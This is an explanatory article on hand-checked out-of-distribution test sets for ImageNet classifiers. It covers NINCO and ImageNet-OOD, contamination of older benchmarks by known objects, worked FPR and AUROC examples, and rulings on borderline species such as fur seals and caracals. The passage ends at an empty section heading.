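# Hand-checked out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet: NINCO and similar benchmarks

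## What an out-of-distribution test measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier learned in training. The usual reference for image classifiers is ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as sea lion, bagel and lakeside. A classifier trained on it gives each photograph a probability for every class. These probabilities add up to one, and there is no extra output for "something else". Fur seal is not among the 1,000 classes, so when the classifier is given a photograph of one, all the probability goes to wrong classes, and a large share may go to sea lion.

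An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should catch an OOD picture before anyone acts on the classifier's label. What happens next depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions calling in a person, putting the system into a safe state, or giving no answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical model that keeps issuing confident diagnoses on difficult cases it should pass to a doctor.

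Testing an out-of-distribution detector requires images that show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and such images are surprisingly hard to find. Three research groups have built collections of them and checked them by hand. NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"; Bitterwolf et al., 2023) has 5,879 images in 64 classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) presents 31,807 images from 637 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) presents the newest and smallest set, with 655 images.

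### The known classes

ImageNet dates from 2009 and takes its structure from WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet groups synonyms into sets called synsets, gives each synset a short definition (its gloss), and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy from general to specific. One branch runs from animal through vertebrate, bird and aquatic bird to swan. A single word can belong to several synsets. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that "crane" names both a bird and a machine, and that ImageNet-1K has a separate class for each.

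The full collection, ImageNet-21K, holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets. As Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) explain in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, its classes overlap because they come from several levels of the hierarchy, so a photograph of a chair may be labeled "chair" or "furniture".

ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet that the organisers of an annual recognition contest chose in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they chose it. None of the 1,000 classes (synsets) may be an ancestor of another, so a list containing "swan" could not also contain "bird". The coverage is uneven, with 120 classes for dog breeds, which the organisers included to test fine distinctions. The dataset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers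 don't release the test labels, so researchers generally evaluate on the validation set.

An OOD test set combines the ImageNet validation images, which serve as the known images, with unknown images added by the test's makers. The unknown images should show nothing from the 1,000 classes. A network may still have trained on images of the same objects, because many classifiers train on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K.

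### What counts as outside

OOD images can be defined by their labels. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a software package that many researchers use to compare detectors, requires that these labels not overlap with the training labels. But a label names only one thing in a picture. Some photographs labeled "table knife" also show a plate, which is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of ImageNet's own validation images show objects from more than one known class.

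Bitterwolf and colleagues instead define an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. An image that shows at least one such object is in-distribution (ID), whatever its original label. The image of a knife beside a plate is therefore ID, and a classifier that answers "plate" with high probability has made no mistake. Fi-ImageNet-1K follows the same strict rule, but several older test sets that many researchers still use do not meet it.

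OOD images also differ in how close they are to the known classes. Near-OOD images resemble a known class in meaning or appearance, as a fur seal resembles a sea lion. Far-OOD images are clearly different, such as the scanned handwritten digits that the 2022 version of OpenOOD used with ImageNet. OpenOOD defined the two groups by how they differ from the training data. Near-OOD sets differ only in what they show, while far-OOD sets also look obviously different as images (a covariate shift). This distinction is hard to apply to ImageNet because its 1,000 classes are so varied. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), OpenOOD now splits the ImageNet test sets by how hard their images are to detect rather than strictly by similarity of meaning. NINCO is in the near-OOD group.

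Open-set recognition, a neighbouring task, also requires the model to classify known images correctly. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) formally define the task as returning, for each image, a probability for every known class and a score for whether the image belongs to any known class. The model has to do well on both. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a tiger "zebra" and the detector accepts the photograph as known. The detector's result is correct in an OOD test, since tiger is a known class, but the wrong label counts as an error in open-set recognition.

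The two fields also tested their methods differently. Open-set researchers typically split one dataset, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back the other four as unknowns. OOD researchers kept the whole training set and brought in images from elsewhere. The difference has shrunk, and Rozumnyi and colleagues note that many authors now use the two terms interchangeably. This has some practical basis, because when Vaze and colleagues compared a range of networks on ImageNet, those that classified known images more accurately also tended to separate unknown images better, with a correlation of 0.88 on the harder of two test sets and 0.63 on the easier one.

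### From a score to a decision

A detector combines a trained classifier with a score. The score s assigns each image x a number, which should be higher for ID images than for OOD images. A threshold τ turns the number into a decision:

- accept x as ID if s(x) ≥ τ
- reject x as OOD if s(x) < τ

The simplest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. For each class k the network first computes a raw number oₖ, called a logit. The softmax function converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities:

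pₖ(x) = exp(oₖ) / (exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(o₁₀₀₀))

MSP is the largest of them:

MSP(x) = max over k of pₖ(x)

The idea is that an unfamiliar picture should spread the probability thinly, so that even the top class gets little. If all 1,000 logits were equal, each class would get 0.1%. But softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest difference between them can produce apparent near-certainty. If 999 logits are equal and the remaining one is 7 higher, its class gets 52% of the probability, and if it is 10 higher, its class gets 96%.

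Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and on average it gave its top digit a probability of 91%, even though the noise contained no digits. This score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), still separated noise from real digits fairly well, because real digits mostly scored even higher. A detector only needs to rank inputs, so MSP can be useful even where it is worthless as a probability.

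*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) credits this paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and judges that MSP was still not trivial to beat five years later. In 2026 Rozumnyi and colleagues still treat MSP as the canonical baseline, alongside twenty other scores, some of which use the network's internal representation of the image. MSP is weak on near-OOD images. For example, with one vision transformer (a widely used type of network), it failed to flag any of NINCO's 91 photographs of the Galápagos fur seal.

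### FPR and AUROC, worked through

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector's overall performance because tests rarely contain equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD images. Rozumnyi and colleagues used 48,365 validation images alongside their 655 OOD images. A detector that accepted every image would be 98.7% accurate without detecting any OOD images. Researchers therefore rely on two other measures, which a small example with invented scores illustrates.

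| Images | Scores, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| 20 ID images | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.91, 0.89, 0.87, 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55, 0.48, 0.31 |
| 10 OOD images | 0.93, 0.76, 0.63, 0.52, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.28, 0.22, 0.15 |

The first measure is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% (FPR). By convention ID is the positive class, so a true positive is a known image that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an unknown one that it accepts. In alarms and medical tests, by contrast, "positive" means that the target was detected.

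The FPR depends on a threshold set using the ID images alone. Accepting 95% of the 20 ID images means accepting 19, so the threshold is the nineteenth-highest score, 0.48, which rejects the image at 0.31. Four of the 10 OOD images score at or above 0.48 (0.93, 0.76, 0.63 and 0.52), so the FPR is 40%. A lower FPR is better. A random score would accept OOD images as often as ID images, so its FPR would be about 95%.

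Thresholds can be low in practice. For two quite different networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues compared, the 95% threshold was an MSP of 38%, so an unknown image passed as known if its top class received at least 38% probability.

The second measure, AUROC, needs no fixed threshold. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Each point on this curve belongs to one threshold. Its height is the share of ID images the detector accepts at that threshold, and its distance to the right is the share of OOD images it accepts. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. The example has 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one ID image and one OOD image. The OOD image at 0.93 scores below 6 of the 20 ID images, the one at 0.76 below 13, and the next two below 16 and 18. The images at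 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 each score below 19, and the last three each score below all 20. So 6 + 13 + 16 + 18 + 57 + 60 = 170 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 170/200, or 85%. Chance performance is 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

The same change can affect the two measures very differently. Suppose the ID image at 0.48 had scored 0.38 instead. The threshold would drop with it, two more OOD images would pass, and the FPR would rise from 40% to 60%. Only two pairs would change order, so the AUROC would fall from 85% to 84%. FPR depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, which set the threshold, while AUROC averages over the whole range of thresholds, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still accept half of the OOD images.

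FPRs from different papers are comparable only if they were averaged in the same way. For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues compute the FPR for each of the 64 classes and then take the mean, so a clam species with 31 photographs counts as much as a salamander with 176. Pooling all the images would give a somewhat different figure.

### Hard to tell apart, yet truly outside

Both measures assume that every image in the out-of-distribution set is outside the known classes. Handwritten digits easily meet that condition, but a detector that rejects them may still accept every fur seal as a known class. A useful test image has to be outside the known classes and also hard to tell from them, and meeting one requirement makes it harder to meet the other.

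Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a test set that is both clean and challenging without looking through the images by hand. Automatic selection would take a large stock of photographs with labels from outside the 1,000 classes and keep those to which a classifier gives a high MSP. This can mix two kinds of image. In some, the classifier has mistaken an unknown object for a known one, which makes them excellent test images. Others contain a known object that the classifier has correctly recognized. Separating the two automatically would require a detector that already solves the problem the test is supposed to pose.

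Inspecting an image does not always settle whether it is out-of-distribution. Anyone can see that a digit is not a sea lion, but ruling out a fur seal requires some knowledge of seals and a decision about how broadly to define the class "sea lion."

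## Known objects in supposedly unknown images

Before 2023, researchers tested ImageNet detectors mostly on photographs from other collections, and many of those photographs show objects from the 1,000 known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues call this contamination and distinguish two kinds, depending on whether it comes from a whole class or a single image.

In categorical contamination, a supposedly unknown class is the same as a known class or falls under one. One older test set includes "rainbow lorikeet" as an unknown class, although ImageNet-1K has a class for lorikeets. Other sets include pickles and hayfields, although cucumber and hay are known classes. Most or all of the photographs in such a class are in-distribution.

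Incidental contamination occurs when the class itself is unknown but a particular photograph also shows a known object. For example, a photograph of a table knife may also show a plate, and a photograph chosen to illustrate the word "striped" may show a zebra.

A careful reader of the class list can find most categorical contamination and delete the classes responsible, but finding incidental contamination requires looking at the photographs.

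### How the earlier sets chose their images

Several of the most widely used sets come from *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021), which introduced them to test a new detector. For the Places set, Huang and Li took a large collection of scene photographs, picked 50 categories they considered absent from ImageNet-1K, and drew 10,000 images from them at random. They did the same with 110 plant species from iNaturalist, a website where people post observations of wildlife.

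They also used all of Textures, an existing collection of 5,640 images. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) had downloaded these from the internet for *Describing Textures in the Wild*, to illustrate 47 words for visual patterns. Because they were studying patterns, it did not matter to them whether stripes were on a shirt or a zebra.

Species is much larger, with about 700,000 iNaturalist photographs of 1,316 species. Its makers chose species that are not in ImageNet-21K, which should also have excluded them from the smaller ImageNet-1K. But the largest group in the set is fungi, which Bitterwolf and colleagues point out largely coincides with the known class "mushroom". A species that ImageNet does not list by name can still belong to one of its broader classes.

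In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) designed ImageNet-O to be difficult. They removed the ImageNet-1K images from the full ImageNet collection and ran a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the rest. They kept the images that the network assigned to a known class with high confidence. Graduate students memorised the class list and spent several months selecting 2,000 clear images from these by hand.

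Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, objected that a set chosen to fool one network is a narrow test. They also noted that Textures and the iNaturalist plants had been labeled OOD by whole category. To build their own set, OpenImage-O, they had people check images from the general-purpose OpenImages collection one by one, and kept 17,632 without selecting for difficulty.

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) relies on WordNet instead. Vaze and colleagues started from a version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes and set aside the 1,000 known ones. For each remaining class u they counted the steps through the WordNet tree to every known class k, and added up the distances:

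D(u) = d(u, 1) + d(u, 2) + … + d(u, 1000)

They sorted the classes by this total, putting those close to the known classes in SSB-hard and distant ones in SSB-easy. Each set has 1,000 classes and 50,000 images.

The total is a reasonable guide to how unusual a class is, but it does little to prevent overlap with known classes. Suppose one class is a single step from its nearest known class, another is eight steps from its nearest, and both average 14 steps from the other 999. Their totals are 13,987 and 13,994. The first class may be a direct subclass of a known one, yet its total is only seven steps lower.

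### Why separate class names are not enough

All of these methods avoid reusing the names of the known classes. That isn't enough for sets taken from ImageNet-21K, because its classes can lie above or below a known class in the WordNet hierarchy. Deleting the 1,000 known synsets leaves their subclasses in place, along with their parent classes, whose photographs can also show the known class.

A program could find these cases by following the branches of the tree, but it would miss "police dog", which is neither above nor below any other dog class in WordNet. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the photographs in this class mostly show German shepherds, which are a known class. "Alley cat" overlaps with the known cat classes in the same way. WordNet records how the meanings of words are related, and two words can have unrelated entries even when people use them for the same animal.

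Places and Textures have a different problem, because their categories describe scenes and patterns rather than objects. No ImageNet class is called "underwater", but the photographs in that category mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers, which are both known classes. A lagoon can count as a seashore or a lakeshore. The "honeycombed" category in Textures includes pictures of honeycomb, which is also an ImageNet class.

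Even a class that does not overlap with any ImageNet class can contain unsuitable photographs, because a known object may also appear in them. Many of ImageNet's own validation images show more than one known class. Images of the unknown classes came from the web in much the same way, so there is no reason to expect fewer extra objects in them.

### An audit of 400 images per set

To measure the problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the common test sets and checked each image for known objects, leaving unclear images out of the count. The results include three further sets drawn from ImageNet data. ImageNet-1K-OOD has 1,000 randomly chosen classes, COOD has classes that its makers filtered by label, and 360OpenSetClasses has 360 classes from the 2010 ImageNet contest that were not in the 2012 edition.

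| Test set | Source of the images | Images showing a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 scene categories | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K, distant classes | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K, close classes | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K, filtered by class | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K, random classes | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 2010 contest classes | 26.9% |
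| Textures | 47 pattern words | 25.6% |
| Textures, four categories removed | 43 pattern words | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K, images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | OpenImages, checked image by image | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

These shares are precise enough for the purpose. With 400 images, a share near 60% has a sampling error of about five percentage points either way. The unclear images add a similar amount of uncertainty. Places had the most of them, at 6.7% of the sample, and its share of known objects would be about 55% if none of them showed a known object and about 62% if they all did.

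Earlier users of Textures had already removed four categories that overlap with known classes: bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled. As the two Textures rows show, this lowered the share of images with known objects only from 25.6% to 20.0%, so most of the contamination is spread across categories whose names don't suggest an overlap.

SSB-easy has more contamination than SSB-hard, even though its classes are meant to be farther from the known classes. This may be partly because distance is summed over all the known classes, so a class can be one step from one of them and still have a large total. Bitterwolf and colleagues report both kinds of contamination in the benchmark but not how much of each.

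People checked both ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O by hand, yet the share of images with known objects is four times as high in ImageNet-O. This is probably due in large part to how ImageNet-O's candidates were selected, which was by keeping images that a network classified with high confidence. Suppose 10% of the images in a pool show a known object, and the network is highly confident on 60% of those and 5% of the rest. Keeping only the high-confidence images leaves 6% of the original pool with known objects and 4.5% without, so 57% of the remaining images show a known object. The students who checked ImageNet-O therefore had to remove known objects from a set in which the filter had made them more common.

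Hendrycks and colleagues designed ImageNet-O for classifiers that distinguish 200 of the ImageNet classes, but the audit counted objects from all 1,000. Some of the 20.2% may therefore come from the other 800 classes. Those objects don't distort the results of the test as originally designed, but they do when researchers use it with 1,000-class classifiers, as many have since done.

The iNaturalist plant images contain almost no known objects even though Huang and Li selected them by category, so choosing the right subject can produce a clean set. But the set is also easy. With the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those typical of the known classes, one vision transformer wrongly accepted only 0.5% of the plant images once those with known objects were removed. Because detectors make so few errors on this set, it can't be used to tell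 which of them would handle harder images, such as those of fur seals.

### How contamination distorts a score

An OOD test counts every accepted image from the unknown set as an error, even one that shows a known object. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare a vision transformer with a weaker ResNet-50 on a photograph of a flying fox (a large bat) with oranges in the background. Flying fox is an unknown class, but orange is a known one. The transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the detector to accept the image, which counted as an error. The ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so its detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

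The same thing happened with a picture of an almost empty desert road, where only the transformer detected a pole at the side. Even if no current network recognises the object in such an image, the first future network that does will get a worse score for it.

The effect on the FPR is simple to calculate. Let c be the share of images in the set that show a known object, a the rate at which the detector accepts those images, and f its FPR on the images that are truly unknown. Then:

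measured FPR = c × a + (1 − c) × f

A detector that rejects every truly unknown image (f = 0) can still have a high measured FPR on Species. If its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ID images and it accepts contaminating images at the same rate, its measured FPR is 0.57 × 0.95, or about 54%.

This calculation assumes that detectors accept contaminating objects as often as they accept ordinary ID images. In practice they accept them less often, as the results before and after cleaning show. Bitterwolf and colleagues used two scores, MSP and Mahalanobis, to measure the FPR of one vision transformer on the 400 images sampled from each set, then again after removing images that contained known objects or were unclear. The reductions below come from unrounded figures.

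| Test set and score | FPR before cleaning | FPR after cleaning | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species, MSP | 66.2% | 40.7% | 25.6 |
| Species, Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 16.3% | 33.2 |
| Places, MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% | 19.6 |
| Places, Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% | 26.3 |

Solving the formula for a with these numbers gives the acceptance rate for the contaminating images. On Species, it is about 85% with MSP and 75% with Mahalanobis. On Places, ignoring the few unclear images, it is about 73% with MSP and 76% with Mahalanobis. These rates are well below 95%, probably because many of the objects are small, partly hidden or in the background. At the Species rates, a detector that made no mistakes on unknown images would still have a measured FPR of 42% to 49%. The predicted 54% is therefore too high for this network, but the conclusion hardly changes.

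Contamination also hides differences between detectors. Mahalanobis beats MSP by 7.9 points on the cleaned Places images but by only 1.2 points on the original sample, from which a researcher would reasonably have concluded that the two detectors were equally good.

On Species, Mahalanobis leads by 16.7 points before cleaning and 24.4 after. About 10.5 of the 16.7 points come from the truly unknown images. The other 6 or so arise because Mahalanobis wrongly rejected more of the images that show known objects, and the contaminated test scores those rejections as correct.

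Some published results must include many mistakes of this kind. In *MOS*, Huang and Li report an FPR of 49.5% on Places for their own method, the best of the six they compared. If 59.5% of the images show known objects, as in the audit, the detector must have rejected at least a sixth of those, even if it rejected every unknown image. A detector can reach a very low FPR on this set only by rejecting images of known objects such as hay, corn and seashores.

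The strict definition of OOD may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because it also counts images in which the known object is incidental, such as a pole beside a desert road. A rule that considered only the main subject would give lower shares, but it would still count photographs whose main subject is a known object, such as a lorikeet or a mushroom.

### Cleaned subsets, and the sets still in use

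Bitterwolf and colleagues released the 2,715 images that passed their audit, drawn from eleven datasets. They recommend that anyone who evaluates a detector on one of the original sets also report the result on its cleaned version, so readers can see whether contamination affected the conclusions.

The cleaned versions are small. Only about 150 of the 400 Places images remain, so a single image changes the FPR by more than half a point, and an FPR of 40% could be off by roughly eight points either way by chance. The cleaned sets are large enough to reveal a distortion of 20 or 30 points, but too small to separate two detectors of similar quality. Cleaned versions of easy sets are also still easy.

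Researchers still use the original versions. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) evaluates detectors on the 2021 Places images and describes them as filtered to eliminate overlap with the known classes. It also describes the full Textures set as disjoint from the known object categories. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses the same selection from Places and calls it a widely adopted benchmark. Reusing these images makes new results comparable with older ones but carries over the same errors.

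### The same overlap in object detection

A similar problem turned up in object detection, where a model draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) examined what they believe was the only benchmark then in use for unknown objects in this field. Its known classes come from Pascal-VOC, a dataset with 20 object categories, or from BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes. The supposedly unknown images come from the datasets COCO and OpenImages.

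The benchmark counts every box that a model draws on an unknown image as wrong, without checking what is inside the box, so it depends heavily on unknown images containing no known objects. Yet Montoya and colleagues found 106 supposedly unknown images that contain people or parts of people, and 142 that contain dining tables. Person and dining table are both known classes in Pascal-VOC. The paper gives counts rather than percentages, so the overlap is hard to compare with the ImageNet figures.

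These errors have the same causes as labeling errors in ImageNet. Many pictures with dining tables have labels for the spoons, knives, glasses and food but not for the table. OpenImages has separate labels for a human nose, hair or hand, so a search for "person" can miss a picture of a face. Montoya and colleagues first used a program to remove images whose labels overlapped with the known classes, then checked the remaining images one at a time for unlabeled people and tables.

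## Deciding whether a similar species or object is in or out

ImageNet doesn't directly specify whether a fur seal belongs to the known class "sea lion". It provides only the synset's synonyms (its keywords) and gloss, which were written for WordNet to record what English words mean, not to sort photographs of similar species.

### Why the border is unclear

The keywords of a class aren't always synonyms. The keywords for the orangutan class are "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The first three apply to any orangutan, but *Pongo pygmaeus* is the scientific name of the Bornean species only, so a Sumatran orangutan fits the first three keywords but not the fourth.

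The photographs within a class also vary. ImageNet's makers searched the web for variations of each keyword, then had people confirm that the results matched the synset's definition. A search for "orangutan" finds both species, so the class probably contains both. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that many ImageNet images fit one of their class's keywords but not all of them.

Everyday animal names also don't always match biological groups. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked specialists to review the 269 ImageNet classes for wild animals, and the specialists found about 31 of them (11.5%) unclear. One class combines "hognose snake", "puff adder" and "sand viper", although hognose snakes and sand vipers are different species.

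The class "cricket" is also unclear. One specialist explained that the word can mean only the true crickets, a single family of insects, or almost any relative that isn't a grasshopper. Katydids belong only to the wider group. The specialist wouldn't normally call them crickets, but people in the UK call them bush-crickets. A katydid is therefore an unknown object only if the class is limited to true crickets.

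The specialists also found that 11.9% of the classes overlap with another class. For example, a meerkat is a kind of mongoose, and ImageNet-1K has a class for each. Such overlap is a problem for measuring classification accuracy, but it does no harm in an OOD test, because a meerkat is in-distribution either way. The katydid is a harder case because it may not belong to any known class.

### How NINCO draws the line

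Bitterwolf and colleagues use a strict rule: a class is OOD only if it falls under no keyword of any known class. If M(w) is everything that a keyword w can mean, an object x qualifies only if

x ∉ M(w) for every keyword w of all 1,000 classes.

A species or object that matches even one keyword of an ImageNet class does not count as out-of-distribution. If it matches some of the class's keywords but not others, it is treated as neither in nor out of distribution, and NINCO omits it.

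For each candidate class, they worked through the following steps:

1. Take a named class from an existing or newly collected set of photographs, such as a species on iNaturalist.
2. Compare it with the WordNet glosses of similar known classes, and with dictionary definitions of their keywords and of the candidate's own name.
3. For living things, check how iNaturalist classifies the species. For difficult cases, consult further sources such as Wikipedia.
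4. Keep the class only if no keyword covers it, then go through its photographs for known objects.

The Sumatran orangutan is unsuitable as an out-of-distribution class because the word "orangutan" covers it. A detector that accepts it as an orangutan is correct in ordinary English, even though a biologist could reasonably call it a different species from *Pongo pygmaeus*.

Bitterwolf and colleagues count the northern elephant seal as out-of-distribution. It looks somewhat like a sea lion, which is an ImageNet class, but they judge that it isn't one, partly because it has no external ears, unlike sea lions. They give it only as an illustration, and it is not among NINCO's 64 classes.

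The same care is visible in some object classes. One is called "water dispenser (jugless)", presumably because many dispensers have a large jug on top and "water jug" is a known class.

### Six rulings examined

Bitterwolf and colleagues explain the orangutan and elephant seal cases but don't publish a reason for each class they accepted. Readers can check some of the borderline decisions against the keywords and WordNet glosses of the nearest known classes.

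| NINCO class | Nearest known classes and their keywords | WordNet's gloss, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | large eared seals of the northern Pacific, related to fur seals but without their valuable coat |
| False killer whale | killer whale, killer, orca, grampus, sea wolf, *Orcinus orca* | predatory black-and-white toothed whale with a large dorsal fin |
| Marbled newt | common newt, *Triturus vulgaris* | small semiaquatic salamander |
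| | eft | newt in its land-dwelling stage |
| Cat-faced spider | barn spider, *Araneus cavaticus* | orange and tan spider with banded legs that spins an orb web |
| | garden spider, *Aranea diademata* | spider common in European gardens |
| Donut | bagel, beigel | glazed, yeast-raised, doughnut-shaped roll with a hard crust |
| Caracal | lynx, catamount | short-tailed wildcats, usually with tufted ears |

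Donuts are clearly outside ImageNet's bagel class. WordNet's definition compares a bagel's shape to a donut's, which makes sense only if they are different things, and people don't use either word for the other. Many detectors still confuse the two, but that is a detection error and doesn't make the label ambiguous.

The false killer whale is nearly as clear a case. Its name contains "killer whale", but it belongs to a different genus and is dark all over instead of black and white. The only ambiguous keyword is "grampus", an old name that some dictionaries also apply to other small whales.

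The Galápagos fur seal needs a different argument from the elephant seal because fur seals and sea lions both have external ears and belong to the same family, the eared seals. The main difference is that fur seals have dense underfur. Genetic studies have not found that fur seals and sea lions form separate branches of the family, so biology alone doesn't clearly separate them.

Fur seals fall outside ImageNet's "sea lion" class by definition. WordNet's gloss for "sea lion" mentions them as relatives with a different coat, and the class has no second keyword that might cover them. The difference is also visible in photographs. When Bitterwolf and colleagues gave NINCO's fur seal images to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, it labeled 92% of them "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion".

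Calling the marbled newt out-of-distribution is easier to dispute. It is a different species from the common newt, and ImageNet-1K has no general class for newts. But ImageNet-1K does have a class called "eft", which WordNet defines as any newt in its land-dwelling stage. Young marbled newts live on land, so by the strict rule a photograph of one could be in-distribution. Photographs of adults in water don't raise this problem.

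The cat-faced spider and the barn spider are different species in the genus *Araneus*. If scientific names define the class, the cat-faced spider is clearly not a barn spider. Common names are looser, since people call more than one kind of orb-weaving spider a "barn spider" and many more a "garden spider". Cat-faced spiders also often build their webs around buildings. A strict reading of every keyword could exclude them from the test set for the same reason as the Sumatran orangutan.

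The caracal is probably the weakest of the six. Zoologists now place this African and Asian cat in a different genus from the lynxes, but WordNet follows an older classification, giving "desert lynx" as a synonym and listing the caracal directly under lynx. The class would therefore count as contaminated under WordNet but not under current taxonomy. Bitterwolf and colleagues consulted both kinds of source, so their inclusion of the caracal suggests that they followed current taxonomy here.

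These disputes affect only a few classes. NINCO's images are grouped by class, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing a result for each class, so someone who disagrees with a decision can leave out that class and recalculate the average.

### How ImageNet-OOD avoids the disputes

Yang and colleagues tried to remove whole subject areas where it is hard to decide whether a similar species or object is in or out. They wanted out-of-distribution photographs that differed from ImageNet-1K only in what they showed, so they started from a processed version of ImageNet-21K and excluded classes in several rounds.

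They first removed the 1,000 known classes, along with their hypernyms (broader terms, such as "frozen dessert" for "ice cream") and hyponyms (narrower terms).

They then removed everything under "organism", because WordNet mixes scientific groups with everyday categories and misses some of the links between them, as with "police dog". For instance, it doesn't place cattle under "herbivore", so the first round alone would have left "herbivore", with its pictures of cattle, in the test set.

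The published class list doesn't quite match this description. It contains no animals, but it includes plants, such as the prickly pear, and nine kinds of people, such as nurses and astronauts. WordNet classifies both plants and people as organisms.

The exclusions left 5,074 candidates. Checking each against all 1,000 known classes would have taken 5,074,000 comparisons, so Yang and colleagues looked only at sister classes, which share a direct parent with a known class. The sisters of "microwave" include "food processor" and "oven", because all three are kitchen appliances. Looking only at sisters reduced the candidates to 2,874 and the comparisons to 13,831.

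For each pair, they looked at example images and kept the candidate only if it was clearly distinct. A viola looks almost exactly like a violin unless the two are side by side, so ImageNet's labelers could easily have confused them. "Aqualung" names a piece of breathing equipment and is far from "scuba diver" in WordNet, but nearly all photographs in both classes show a diver wearing one.

The shortcut assumes that a candidate is unlikely to be confused with a known class in a distant part of the tree. This assumption failed for the aqualung, and Yang and colleagues caught the error only in a later check for visually similar images.

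### The dog-and-vehicle argument

Yang and colleagues also excluded some classes because training may not determine how broadly a classifier defines each known class, even if the labels contain no mistakes. Suppose a classifier has only two known classes, dog and vehicle. It could learn to separate animals from vehicles without learning anything specific to dogs, and nothing in its training favors the narrower rule.

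A cat shown to this network is OOD by its label, because the label is a new class. But if the network has learned the category "animal", the cat is just an unfamiliar example of that category. Yang and colleagues call this a semantically grounded covariate shift and consider it too ambiguous for a test of new classes.

To find such cases, they located the common ancestor of every pair of known classes in WordNet. They then expanded each known class to cover everything under the node one level below a common ancestor. In the example, "dog" expands to "animal", so "cat" is no longer clearly outside it. A class has less room to expand when other known classes are close to it, because the network must already have learned to tell them apart.

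Sea lion is the only seal in ImageNet-1K, and the other marine mammals are two whales and the dugong. A network could therefore classify its training images well by treating anything shaped like a seal as a sea lion. By this argument, NINCO's Galápagos fur seal is a doubtful test, even though the name "sea lion" clearly excludes it. NINCO's marbled newt is a fairer test because a network trained on ImageNet-1K already has to tell apart the common newt, the eft and three other salamanders.

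The argument explains well why a network might accept a fur seal, but it's a weaker reason to leave fur seals out of a test. Someone counting sea lions needs to know that the system will also count fur seals, even if that mistake is reasonable given its training data. Excluding such cases also removes many of the unknown objects that are hardest to detect. But a researcher testing whether a particular score can detect new classes has a reason to exclude them, because the training classes, rather than the score, could be responsible for a poor result.

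### What each choice costs

The two datasets make opposite trade-offs. Of NINCO's 64 classes, 37 are living things, 35 of them from the Species collection. Banning all organisms would therefore remove more than half of the classes, including the fur seal, newt and spider, which are among the most difficult. The remaining classes would still include difficult objects and foods, such as donuts, but would no longer test whether a detector can tell an unknown animal from a similar known one.

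ImageNet-OOD depends much less on zoological judgment than NINCO does, and it covers about ten times as many classes. Most of the sorting relied on WordNet's structure, which made this scale possible.

The final list still reflects gaps in WordNet. It includes "tank engine", a type of steam locomotive that carries its water in tanks on the engine itself. "Steam locomotive" is a known class, so a photograph of a tank engine is in-distribution by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition. Excluding organisms also doesn't resolve the unclear borders that can exist between classes of objects.

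NINCO's disputed species are worth including for someone building a wildlife classifier, provided that results are available for each class. ImageNet-OOD's broader list is more useful for comparing scores on new kinds of objects, because a few debatable species could distract from the main result.

### Holding out species from one dataset

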